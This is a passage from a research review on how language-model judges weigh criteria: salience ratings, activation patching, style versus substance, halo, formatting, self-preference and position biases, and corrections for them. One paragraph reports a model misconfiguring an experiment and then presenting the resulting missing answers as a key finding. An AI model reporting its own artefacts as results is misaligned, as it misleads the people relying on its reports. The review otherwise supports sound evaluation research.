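In all four fields, GPT-4o's stated ratings agreed with the experts at least as well as the experts agreed with each other. This is possible because a ranking close to the average opinion can be closer to each expert's ranking than the experts' rankings are to one another. Each field had only 10 to 21 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. Trienes and colleagues describe the match with people as weak to moderate, but given these results it is hard to conclude that GPT-4o's stated ratings were much worse than an expert's. The criticism that models misjudge importance applies better to the smaller models and to what all the models did in their summaries.

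Agreement among the astrophysics experts was low, and some of them disagreed sharply. Correlations between pairs of experts averaged 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so at least one pair must have ranked the questions in partly opposite orders. The five experts rated the importance of mentioning the challenges or limitations that a study addresses as 1, 1, 5, 2 and 4. One would most likely leave out these challenges or limitations, while another considered them the main body of a discussion section.

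A judge that gives limitations a weight of 3, or any other weight, will look wrong to most of the astrophysics experts. They shared no standard, so correcting the weights would only mean choosing one expert's preferences over another's. For statistical results, however, all three physicians wanted the same thing, and the models' summaries often failed to provide it. Training or a better prompt could in principle correct that failure.

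Low agreement may also mean that the question was too vague. Trienes and colleagues point out that some questions suit theoretical papers better than observational ones, and that the experts' personal interests probably influenced their ratings. The experts also had to imagine a "typical reader" instead of someone with a particular problem. An astronomer deciding whether to rely on a measurement needs to know its limitations, while one skimming for new results may not. If the instructions had described one of these readers, the five ratings might have been much closer.

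Before deciding that a judge weighs topics wrongly, researchers need to know how well people agree on which topics matter. Trienes and colleagues advise users to state their priorities in the prompt or build them in during training, but didn't test how much either would help. They also warn against treating the expert ratings as a gold standard, since people may rate topics one way but prioritize them differently when writing summaries. The models showed the same discrepancy, but the experts never wrote summaries, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have been more consistent.

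### Where a rating forms inside a judge

Summaries and ratings provide only external evidence of a model's preferences. *Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) examines the internal calculations of two small judges, Themis and Prometheus, as they rate news summaries from 1 to 5. Themis is based on Llama 3 8B and Prometheus on Mistral 7B, and both were trained specifically to evaluate text.

GPT-4o copied each summary and inserted one error into the copy. Four types of error affected readability: a wrong preposition, a wrong tense, a misspelling or scrambled word order. The other four affected accuracy: a swapped name, a wrong number or date, a pronoun that refers to the wrong thing, or a reversed meaning, as when "approved" becomes "rejected".

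Both judges process text in 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. They represent each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. Within a layer, attention first moves information between words, then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each word separately. The rating comes from the numbers at the last position in the prompt.

Activation patching tests which of these numbers affect the rating. The researchers run the judge on the clean summary and save its internal values, then run it on the flawed summary. At one layer and position, they replace the flawed run's values with the saved ones and let the calculation continue. If the rating recovers, the values at that point carried information about the error. The size of the recovery is

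effect = (X_patched − X_flawed) / (X_clean − X_flawed)

In one version of the test, X is the expected rating, which is the average of the ratings 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. If the expected rating is 4.5 for the clean summary, 3.5 for the flawed one and 4.0 for the patched run, the effect is 0.5, meaning that patching restored half of the lost rating.

The logit lens shows at which layer the judge arrives at a rating. A language model normally converts only its last layer's values into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the values after every layer and gives the probabilities of the ratings 1 to 5 at each one. The results are approximate, because earlier layers may represent a rating in a form that this conversion can't decode.

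The two methods showed a similar sequence in both judges. The MLPs in layers 0 to 5 registered the error at the altered word. Attention in the middle layers, mainly 13 to 15 in Themis, carried the information to the last position, and later MLPs converted it into a rating. In Themis, the five ratings had almost no probability until about layer 22. Their probability then rose steeply, most sharply at layer 26 (layer 25 in Prometheus), regardless of the type of error. The depths were the same when Vasava and Jiang repeated the experiment on shorter summaries of BBC articles.

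Llama 3 8B, which was not trained as a judge, computed its rating in a similar way to Themis, but the rating formed two layers later. Training a model as a judge therefore seems to adjust an existing process instead of creating a new one.

In these results, a judge registers an error many layers before it forms a rating. It could therefore in principle detect the error but give it too little weight, which would be a weighting failure rather than a detection failure. Vasava and Jiang didn't observe this, because they analysed only the pairs in which the error had changed the rating.

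### An order of severity without a reader

The final ratings also imply an order of severity among errors. Themis typically gave a 2 to summaries with a swapped name or reversed meaning, a 4 to those with a tense error and a 3 to the rest. Prometheus gave a 1 for swapped names and reversed meanings and a 4 for most other errors. This order looks sensible, since accusing the wrong person is a worse error than writing "accuses" instead of "accused".

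Themis did less well in the middle of the order, where it gave the same rating of 3 whether the summary had a misspelled word or a wrong number or date. A reader could easily correct the spelling but might have no way of knowing that a death toll was wrong. Users see the same whole-number rating for both errors, though the probabilities behind it may differ slightly.

The order ranks kinds of error, not topics by what a reader needs. In a report of a robbery, confusing the suspect with the victim is far more serious than misnaming a passer-by, but both are swapped names, and the experiment doesn't show whether the judges treated them differently. The prompts also don't describe a reader or what that reader wants to know.

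The judges' instructions may also explain part of the order. Prometheus received five examples before each rating, all with a rubric about how accurately and completely the summary captured the main facts. A judge that follows such a rubric will penalise a swapped name more than a tense error, however it would rank them without the rubric.

Another problem is that some of the patching tests left out pairs whose expected rating changed by less than 0.05 points, because the formula becomes unreliable when its denominator is close to zero. Only about 25–40% of the pairs with readability errors and 50–70% of those with accuracy errors met this threshold. So in roughly a third to a half of the pairs with accuracy errors, the planted error hardly affected the rating. These excluded pairs could show whether the judge missed the error or registered it but gave it almost no weight.

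None of the eight errors was an omission, and the researchers collected no human ratings of how severe the errors were. They expect people to penalise a swapped name more than a spelling mistake, which is plausible, but they leave a formal check to future work.

A more direct test would put the same kind of error in a central fact and in a minor one, then change the reader's question so that the minor fact became central. If the judge weighs facts by the reader's needs, it should penalise the error in the central fact more heavily both before and after the change. Activation patching could then show whether the question affects how the judge registers the error or only how it forms the rating.

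### Newer models and real research

The models in the salience experiment are now old. The stronger models' stated ratings were closer to the experts', with agreement of 0.16 for OLMo, a small open model, and 0.53 for GPT-4o. Current models may well be even better at rating a list of questions, but recent evidence from the research organisation Epoch AI suggests that they still have trouble identifying what matters in real research.

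Epoch gave models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and designing experiments. Each model had about the same background information as a new employee and one attempt per task.

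Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They add that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it, and that the requirements the models met may have been the easier ones.

Mantell and Stewart report that the leading models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and fell short on those that required broader judgment, such as interpreting results. In two of the failures, the models misjudged what was important. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the tested models too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. In a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a chart with too much information, while Epoch's designer made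 a simple one that communicated the point.

The chart looks like a weighting failure, since the model included details it should have left out. Astra's mistake looks more like a detection failure, since it seems not to have detected that its own setup caused the missing answers. A 22% failure rate would have been worth reporting if the missing answers had reflected the models' abilities.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer versions of the leading models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met Epoch's standard for employees either. That verdict covers the work as a whole, so it doesn't show how often the models misjudged what was important.

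Epoch's employees work to a common standard, so these failures are harder to excuse than a disagreement about astrophysics summaries. However, the tests cover a few tasks at one organisation, and they mostly measure how well models produce research, not how well they grade it. A model that misses the main result in its own data might still recognise it in someone else's report, especially with a reference answer that includes it. Epoch's percentages also can't be compared with GPT-4o's 0.53, because they measure the quality of finished work, not agreement about which topics matter.

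## Judges that favour style when told to apply several criteria

A judge can misjudge the importance of whole criteria as well as single facts. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had judges score answers on five criteria and then give an overall verdict, without telling them how to weight the criteria. The overall verdicts matched the style scores almost perfectly and the correctness scores less well. In a second experiment, a rude tone counted against answers far more than a false fact did. Feuer and colleagues concluded that judges put style ahead of factuality and safety. Their experiments allow other explanations, and later tests with better controls show that the effect of style varies widely between judges.

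### Five criteria and one verdict

Both experiments used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had asked chatbots. The judge compares a model's answer to each question with one from an early version of GPT-4, and the model's score depends on how often it wins. Feuer and colleagues rewrote the prompt so that the judge first compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. They instructed the judge not to mix the criteria but didn't specify how much each one should count towards the verdict.

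The judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the models they graded were versions of Llama 3 8B trained in different ways. For each criterion, the team calculated how closely the models' scores on it followed their overall scores.

| Criterion | Average correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
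| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues reasoned that one might expect a judge to weigh the criteria equally if it isn't told how to prioritise them. They took the uneven correlations as evidence that judges implicitly reweight the criteria.

The researchers were worried because developers use such scores to decide which training methods work. One small Llama model had outranked GPT-4, which they attributed to its long, didactic and blandly polite answers. In another comparison, extra training on preferred answers raised a model's Arena-Hard score from 18.0 to 40.8, while its score on tests of knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. However, its safety score rose from 43.9 to 48.9, so the judge may have been rewarding more than style.

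### Why the correlations are not weights

A criterion's score can correlate strongly with the verdict without influencing it. Feuer and colleagues also analysed 12,000 individual judgments by GPT-4o and found that the scores for correctness, completeness and style tended to rise and fall together. Their results imply a correlation of about 0.81 between style and correctness. If a judge based its verdict entirely on correctness, style would still have a correlation of about 0.81 with the verdict.

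The reverse can happen too. In the same judgments, completeness and conciseness had a correlation of about −0.28, since fuller answers tend to be longer. Suppose a judge gives completeness a weight of 0.7 and conciseness a weight of 0.3. If both scores vary by the same amount, the correlation between conciseness and the verdict is

(0.3 − 0.28 × 0.7) / √(0.7² + 0.3² − 2 × 0.28 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.15

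This is close to the 0.114 that Feuer and colleagues found, even though conciseness supplies almost a third of the weight. The problem with safety is different, because most of the models had nearly identical safety scores. Even a judge that weighted safety heavily had little basis for preferring one model to another.

The order of the correlations is better evidence. If correctness had decided the verdicts, it should have had a higher correlation than style, but its correlation was lower. However, these correlations are between whole models' scores, which are averaged over hundreds of questions and so hide what happens in a single comparison.

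Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, used a regression to find the weighted sum of the five criterion scores that best predicted each judge's individual verdicts on the same benchmark. For GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the 2024 judges, this sum explained 70% of the variation in verdicts. Style alone can't explain more than all five criteria together, so the correlation between style scores and those verdicts was at most √0.70, or about 0.84. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same calculation gives at most 0.72.

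After the team converted the verdicts into model rankings, the weighted sum explained 99.8% of the variation. Averaging across questions cancels much of what is specific to each one and leaves the broad differences between models. This is probably a large part of why the original experiment got 0.999.

The criterion scores explained even less for some other judges. The scores from DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open model, explained about 10% of the variation in its verdicts when it didn't reason first and 29% when it did, even after the team allowed for interactions between criteria. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) treats the unexplained part as the influence of factors outside the rubric. That probably overstates the problem, because random variation is also unexplained. The 2025 prompt also had judges consider how much each criterion should count for the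 kind of question asked. A regression with one fixed set of weights would make a judge look erratic if it sensibly gave style more weight for a poem than for a proof.

The style scores are also hard to interpret because the same judge produced them in the same reply as the verdict, and style was the last criterion on the list before the verdict. A judge might form a general impression of an answer and then give a style score to match. The style score and the verdict would then agree almost perfectly, even though style had not caused the verdict.

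### When one impression spreads across the scores

This is the halo effect, in which an overall impression spreads into scores that are meant to be separate. For example, a teacher who admires an essay's argument may overlook its spelling mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* traces the idea to a 1920 paper by Thorndike on human ratings.

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found signs that GPT-3.5 confuses criteria. When the model rated news summaries, most of the correlations between its scores for different criteria were much higher than those between human experts' scores. Its explanations of its fluency ratings also mentioned other qualities.

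A related problem is anchoring, in which an earlier score pulls later ones towards it. This can happen because a language model writes its reply piece by piece, and what it has already written can influence what comes next. Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance in a single reply. Summaries that scored high for coherence also tended to score high on the criteria after it.

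That could mean that coherent summaries are also better in other ways. But Stureborg and colleagues also varied where in the reply GPT-4 scored coherence, while the summaries stayed the same. The correlation between GPT-4's coherence scores and the experts' was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when it came second, 0.359 when it came third and 0.368 when it came last. The loss of accuracy is small, but the obvious explanation is the scores GPT-4 had already given.

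Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested for halo with newer judges. Twelve models scored 2,377 student essays, of which 1,400 were in English and 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is graded on five criteria.

Good writers often do well on every criterion, so some correlation between scores is legitimate. To allow for this, Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the criterion. Sunkavalli then subtracted the predictions from the actual scores and defined halo as the average correlation between the differences for each pair of criteria. A judge has high halo if, for example, its scores for grammar and argument are repeatedly both higher or both lower than predicted.

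The judges averaged 0.26 on the Portuguese essays, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. They seemed worse than trained human raters, who averaged about 0.15, but the humans had scored different essays, in English, with a different rubric. When Sunkavalli had 11 of the judges score those same English essays on the same traits, the judges seemed better than the humans.

| English essays | Judges' halo, range | Judges' halo, median | Two human raters |
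|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In both sets, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters, so there is no credible evidence that the effect is stronger in the judges than in trained people.

It is too early to conclude that the judges show less halo than the human raters. The human raters' figures were only 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted the statistical model to their scores alone, and rose to 0.36 to 0.59 when the judges' scores were included. One likely reason is that the combined data had 11 judges and only 2 people, so the predictions mostly reflect the judges' opinions. A person who liked an essay more than the judges did would then score it above the prediction on every trait, which the method counts as halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and acknowledges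 running the second comparison only after seeing the first result.

The audit also tested a simple remedy, asking for each criterion in a separate call. When six inexpensive judges scored 125 essays this way, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six. Separate calls remove anchoring because the judge can't see its earlier scores, but a general impression of the essay can still affect each score. Lower halo also doesn't guarantee more accurate scores, and someone still has to choose a formula for combining them. On Arena-Hard, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* found that scoring the criteria one at a time changed the scores considerably but not the ranking of models.

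### Four ways to damage an answer

Feuer and colleagues' second experiment avoids some of these problems because it changes the answers and records the effect on the verdict. They altered every answer from their best-scoring model in the same way, then had GPT-4o-mini judge the altered answers with the same five criteria.

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Bland: repetitive wording with fewer different words | 8% |
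| Wrong: one important fact changed | 13% |
| Concise: compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic: rude and jeering throughout | 96% |

The percentages are relative to the original score. If the original answers had won 40% of their comparisons, the versions with a false fact would have won about 35% and the sarcastic ones less than 2%.

The changes were not the same size, so the results may be less damning than they look. In one example, a user asks how to build a chatbot that answers questions from spreadsheets and PDF files, and the model replies with a long plan. The "wrong" version reverses a single line, recommending that the data be formatted inconsistently to make searching easier, and leaves the rest intact. A reader might well spot the mistake. The sarcastic version, which GPT-4o-mini wrote after being told to try to annoy the reader, mocks the user in almost every line.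 Many people would probably prefer the plan with one bad line.

The judge was also following its instructions when it penalised sarcasm, because the prompt defines good style as "conversational and friendly" unless the user asks for something else. The compressed answers lost substance along with style. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to remove helpful tips and comments in code, and its short version of the chatbot plan no longer explains which tool suits which kind of data. A judge could reasonably give that version a lower score for completeness.

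The mildest change of style lowered the score less than the false fact did. The bland version of the chatbot plan opens with "What a great idea!" where the original has "What a fantastic idea!", and much of the rest is nearly the same. The experiment therefore shows that a drastic change of style lowers the score more than a single false statement does, and that a slight change lowers it less, but it doesn't measure the weight of either criterion.

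The small penalty for false facts could also be a detection failure. If a judge notices a fraction p of the errors and takes off d per cent each time it notices one, the average loss is

loss = p × d

The observed result would occur if the judge detected every false fact but gave each too little weight, deducting 13%, or if it detected only a fifth of them but weighted those heavily, deducting 65%.

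Superficial improvements do not always raise an answer's score. When Feuer and colleagues added genuine references to another model's answers, the scores fell by 48% to 49%, and the judge often called the references unnecessary. By contrast, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier research in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both model judges and people.

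### Changing style and substance separately

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by writing four versions of each answer, combining good or bad style with true or false content. The scores below are invented.

| | Clear and polite | Clumsy and rude |
|---|---|---|
| All facts correct | 9 | 6 |
| Key fact false | 7 | 4 |

Here bad style lowers the score by 3 points and a false key fact lowers it by 2, whether or not the other fault is present. The polite but wrong answer therefore scores 7, and the rude but correct one scores 6. Whether that is a mistake depends on how serious the two faults are, so people would have to rate their severity beforehand, and the experiment would need mild and severe versions of both. It would also need a paraphrase that changes as many words without making the answer better or worse, to test whether rewording alone affects the score.

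In a separate call, the judge would list the faults in each answer. If it lists the false fact but still prefers the polite answer, it gives the error too little weight. If it does not list the false fact, it probably did not detect it. Scoring each criterion in a separate call would then expose any halo effect, because making an answer rude should not lower its score for correctness.

Hu and colleagues designed 18 kinds of edit, each meant to lower one quality of a text and leave unrelated ones alone, and had human annotators check the effects. In a summary of a chat between two friends, one edit introduces spelling mistakes, and another reverses a statement so that it says Josh will not call Brian after work. The spelling mistakes should lower the score for grammar but not the score for agreement with the original chat. The judges, including GPT-4, confused the criteria.

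Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to the full design in *Style Wins, Substance Loses* and used newer judges. They took 600 research ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences and had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 variants of each. Some variants changed only the style, for example by adding grand claims or a more confident tone. Others removed the supporting substance, introduced a logical flaw or added useful detail. A few set style against substance, for example by presenting a flawed idea in confident language. Human reviewers checked 320 pairs and found that the scientific content was the same in 93.1% of them.

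The table shows the results for four general-purpose judges that received no background literature.

| Judge | Average change in score from style alone | Better idea scored higher | Plain good idea beat well-packaged weak one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.78 | 86% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.49 | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.31 | 51% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.35 | 2% | 1% |

Ji and colleagues emphasise the averages over these four judges and three amounts of background literature, which are 50% for recognising the better idea and 55% for preferring substance when it conflicts with style. Without Llama 3.1 8B, the oldest of the four, the averages rise to 62% and 70%. Ties count as failures, so a score of 50% is not equivalent to chance.

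The smallest judge, Qwen3.5-4B, shows why a judge's sensitivity to style should be measured separately from the weight it gives style. Its scores moved a good deal when only the style changed, yet it chose the better idea in 94% of the conflicts, so substance affected it more than style did. The style measure is also somewhat inflated, because it averages the size of every difference between a restyled idea and its paraphrase. Even a judge that ignored style would score above zero if its scores varied at random.

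Style can still change decisions. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas, restyling them changed about 16% of the top 30. A laboratory that could test only 30 ideas would test some different ones because of their writing style.

Prompting the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring hardly changed the averages. On the conflicts without background literature, Qwen3.5-27B rose from 63% to 85%, but DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 75% to 53%. A small model trained to identify the style of each text and flag it to the judge worked much better. The average on the conflicts rose from 55% to 90%, and recognition of the better idea rose from 50% to 76%. The effect of style alone fell only from 0.57 to 0.50, so most of the gain came from the judges giving more weight to substance. But the small model learned the experiment's own categories of style and might do worse on others.

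### Headings, bullet points and bold type

Soumik (2026), in a different paper also titled *Judging the Judges*, tested a narrower kind of style, formatting. Five judges compared pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple way of adding headings, lists and bold type. A fair judge should call these ties. The bias score is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred markdown minus the share in which it preferred prose.

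| Judge | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 |

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it might be justified. To check, two people compared 30 of the pairs and chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure is rough because the sample is so small, but the gap between people and some of the judges is large.

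Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced the bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Soumik recommends giving all the answers the same formatting before judging, which is probably more reliable because it removes the formatting differences. This wouldn't work where formatting is part of the task.

These pairs show that formatting can break a tie, but not that it can outweigh an error. Soumik also used 200 cases from LLMBar, a test in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive. With the basic prompt, the judges chose the better answer in 67% to 84% of cases. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 74% to 87% but made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro. So these judges usually favoured substance over style, but were still wrong in a sizeable minority of cases. None of the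 judges in either 2026 experiment is among the strongest models now available, and their results varied enough that it is hard to predict how current models would do.

### Judges that favour their own writing

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text, also influences judgments, though no rubric asks for it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues as evidence for it. Feuer and colleagues warned the judge in their prompt not to favour answers that resembled its own style.

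Stureborg and colleagues suggest that judges may favour familiar text. They measured familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the words of a text. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 out of 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.3, and those it rated 2 averaged 8.2. Summaries that human experts gave the same ratings averaged 6.4 and 6.8, so the experts' ratings depended much less on predictability. GPT-4 also gave higher coherence ratings to summaries of more predictable news articles, but the experts did not.

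A judge's own text is likely to be predictable to it, so a bias towards predictable text would also cause self-preference. The same bias would favour other models that write in a similar way. However, Stureborg and colleagues calculated perplexity with an older OpenAI model instead of GPT-4, the judge, so they measured how predictable the text was to a related model.

It is hard to tell self-preference from good judgment, because when Claude prefers an answer by Claude to one by Gemini, that answer may be better. Soumik found that judges choosing between Gemini's and Claude's answers did not consistently favour their own family, and cautions that independently written answers may differ in accuracy or completeness. Judges from unrelated families can provide a baseline. If Claude chose its own answers 65% of the time and unrelated judges chose them 60% of the time, only the extra 5 points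 would suggest self-preference. Having both models rewrite the same answer, with people checking that the content stayed the same, would remove most of the remaining difference in quality.

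## Preference for an answer because of its place in the order

Many language model judges pick a different winner when two answers swap places in the prompt, even though an answer's place has no bearing on its quality. Researchers can test for this position bias without knowing which answer is better, by swapping the answers and asking again. Some recent models show much less of it than the judges of 2023 did, and judging both orders largely cancels the rest, but reducing position bias doesn't help a judge decide which topics matter.

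### The first measurements

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, used 80 questions to compare Vicuna-13B, a small open model, with ChatGPT and with Alpaca-13B, another small model. GPT-4 and ChatGPT judged each pair of answers in both orders, scoring each answer from 1 to 10. The prompt told them not to let the order affect their judgment.

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna wins when first | Vicuna wins when second | Verdicts that changed |
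|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second. With ChatGPT as the judge, putting Vicuna's answers second could make them beat ChatGPT's own on 66 of the 80 questions.

In the same year, Zheng and colleagues tried a harder test, in which GPT-3.5 wrote two similar answers to each question. GPT-4 kept the same verdict after the answers were swapped in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and an early Claude model in 23.8%. When the verdict changed, all three models mostly favoured whichever answer came first. Many of these reversals were probably harmless, because some pairs were so alike that people might not have been able to choose between them either. Part of Claude's bias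 was towards an assistant's name, since it leaned towards the second answer after the team renamed the assistants in the prompt.

GPT-3.5, which Wang and colleagues called ChatGPT, favoured the second answer in their experiment and the first in the other experiment. The direction of the bias can therefore depend on the prompt or the answers, even with the same judge.

### Where the order matters most

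Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in a third paper titled *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judges on 22 tasks. They first sent some prompts three times unchanged to see how often verdicts changed by chance. On general chat questions, GPT-4o almost always repeated its verdict, but it kept the same winner only 76% of the time when the answers swapped places, so most of its reversals came from the order.

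The bias also varied with the task. Claude 3 Haiku picked the same winner in both orders in 57% of comparisons on chat questions but only 23% on software development, where it strongly favoured the second answer. The software prompts also allowed ties, which may explain part of the difference. Zheng and colleagues found that 86% of verdicts on maths and coding stayed the same when the answers were swapped, compared with 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and GPT-4 had accepted many false answers in maths.

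Order matters less when one answer is clearly better. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model, but in 67.5% of those between GPT-3.5 and Claude. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern across their judges, but their measure partly guarantees it. They define the quality gap as the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, and count a reversed verdict as half a win. If a model has W consistent wins and L consistent losses in n pairs, this works out as

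gap = |W − L| / 2n

A judge that always picks the first answer has no consistent wins or losses, so the gap is zero no matter how much the answers differ. A gap of 0.4 requires at least 80% of the verdicts to be consistent. The comparison with LLaMA-13B is better evidence, because that model's weakness was obvious without the judge.

Answer length had little effect on position bias. Adding a third answer made the models less consistent, especially GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose consistency on chat questions fell from 70% to 34%.

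### Recent judges differ widely

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how much the first answer's share of wins differed from one half when every pair was judged in both orders. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.125 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. With Qwen as the judge, one of the two positions won about 69% of the time.

An average like this can understate position bias when a judge favours the first answer on some questions and the second on others. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on only 29 questions. The model preferred the first answer on 17 of them, which could easily be chance, but testing each question separately showed significant position bias on 24.

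Judges seem particularly prone to this bias when they compare summaries. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared 1,200 pairs and could not declare a tie. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% of the verdicts of GPT-OSS-120b, the least affected judge, and 53% of those of DeepSeek-V3.1, the most affected. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports an extreme case in Claude Haiku 4.5, which saw each pair in both orders. It chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 cases, and whichever came first both times in only one.

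Larger models and longer reasoning may reduce position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias was generally most severe in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and that it almost disappeared when models reasoned at length before answering. The study covers position bias in language models generally, and its findings may not apply to a judge comparing two essays, because that task has no definite correct answer.

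### Judges that return probabilities instead of text

A typed decision model (TDM) receives a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. If the question is which of two responses is better, it might return 0.93 for A and 0.07 for B. Most TDMs are language models retrained for this purpose. Perplexity Decider, for example, is the open model Qwen3.8-27B with a decision component in place of its text output.

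In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff tested eight TDMs and seven language-model judges for nine biases. They took the tests from CALM, a benchmark that Ye, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024). In the position-bias test, the judges compared 439 pairs of answers on subjects from programming to role play and were again told to ignore the order.

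The team sent each original prompt twice and the swapped version once, then subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after the swap. The subtraction makes a large difference for some judges. Qwen3.8-27B changed 14.8% of its verdicts after the swap, and Clef, a TDM based on it, changed 13.9%. But when the same prompt was repeated, Qwen changed about 9% and Clef changed none. The order therefore accounts for about 6 changes per 100 verdicts for Qwen and 14 for Clef.

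| Judge | Verdicts per 100 that changed because of the order |
|---|---|
| Five language models from 2026 | 1 to 6 |
| Eight TDMs | 8 to 24 |
| GPT-4o | 21 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that position bias has almost disappeared from the 2026 language models. This conclusion is reasonable for these five judges and these pairs, although the margin of error for Qwen and Claude Haiku 5.5 extends to about 10 changes per 100. The much higher rates for summaries come from other models and include changes that would have happened by chance.

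It isn't clear why TDMs have more position bias than the language models they come from. The cause might be the retraining, or that a TDM writes no explanation before its verdict. Many users may accept the bias because TDMs are cheaper and faster. A typical 2026 language-model judge costs 37 times as much per verdict and takes six times as long. Six of the eight TDMs also gave the same verdict more than 99.7% of the time when given an identical prompt again.

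A TDM's probabilities also show which verdicts to distrust. Lukassen and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and colleagues with Jev, a TDM from the company TypeSafe. Reversing the order of the answers flipped 46% of the verdicts that Jev had given a probability below 0.6, but only 3 of the 1,293 it had given 0.9 or more.

### Judging both orders

The standard correction is to judge every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. Zheng and colleagues declare a winner only if the same answer wins both times, and otherwise call a tie. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), for example, still uses this rule. Wang and colleagues instead average each answer's scores from the two orders. The next section describes Soumik's comparison of corrections for several biases.

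A simple logistic model shows what averaging does. Let q be answer A's advantage in quality and b the boost that an answer gets from coming first:

P(A wins when first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q + b))

P(A wins when second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q − b))

With q = 0.4 and b = 1, A wins with probability 0.80 when it comes first and 0.35 when it comes second. The average is 0.58, which correctly puts A ahead. In this model the average favours the better answer however large the position effect is.

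The average still understates A's advantage, because quality alone would give A a probability of 0.60. The logistic curve flattens towards its ends, so coming first raises A's probability by 0.20, while coming second lowers it by 0.24. A larger position effect pulls the average closer to 0.5. With b = 3, the average is only 0.52, and a large difference in quality could look like almost none.

If a judge returns probabilities, averaging the log-odds over both orders gives a better correction. The log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), are 1.4 for the first order and −0.6 for the second, so their average is 0.4, which is exactly q. This works only if the position effect is equally strong in both orders.

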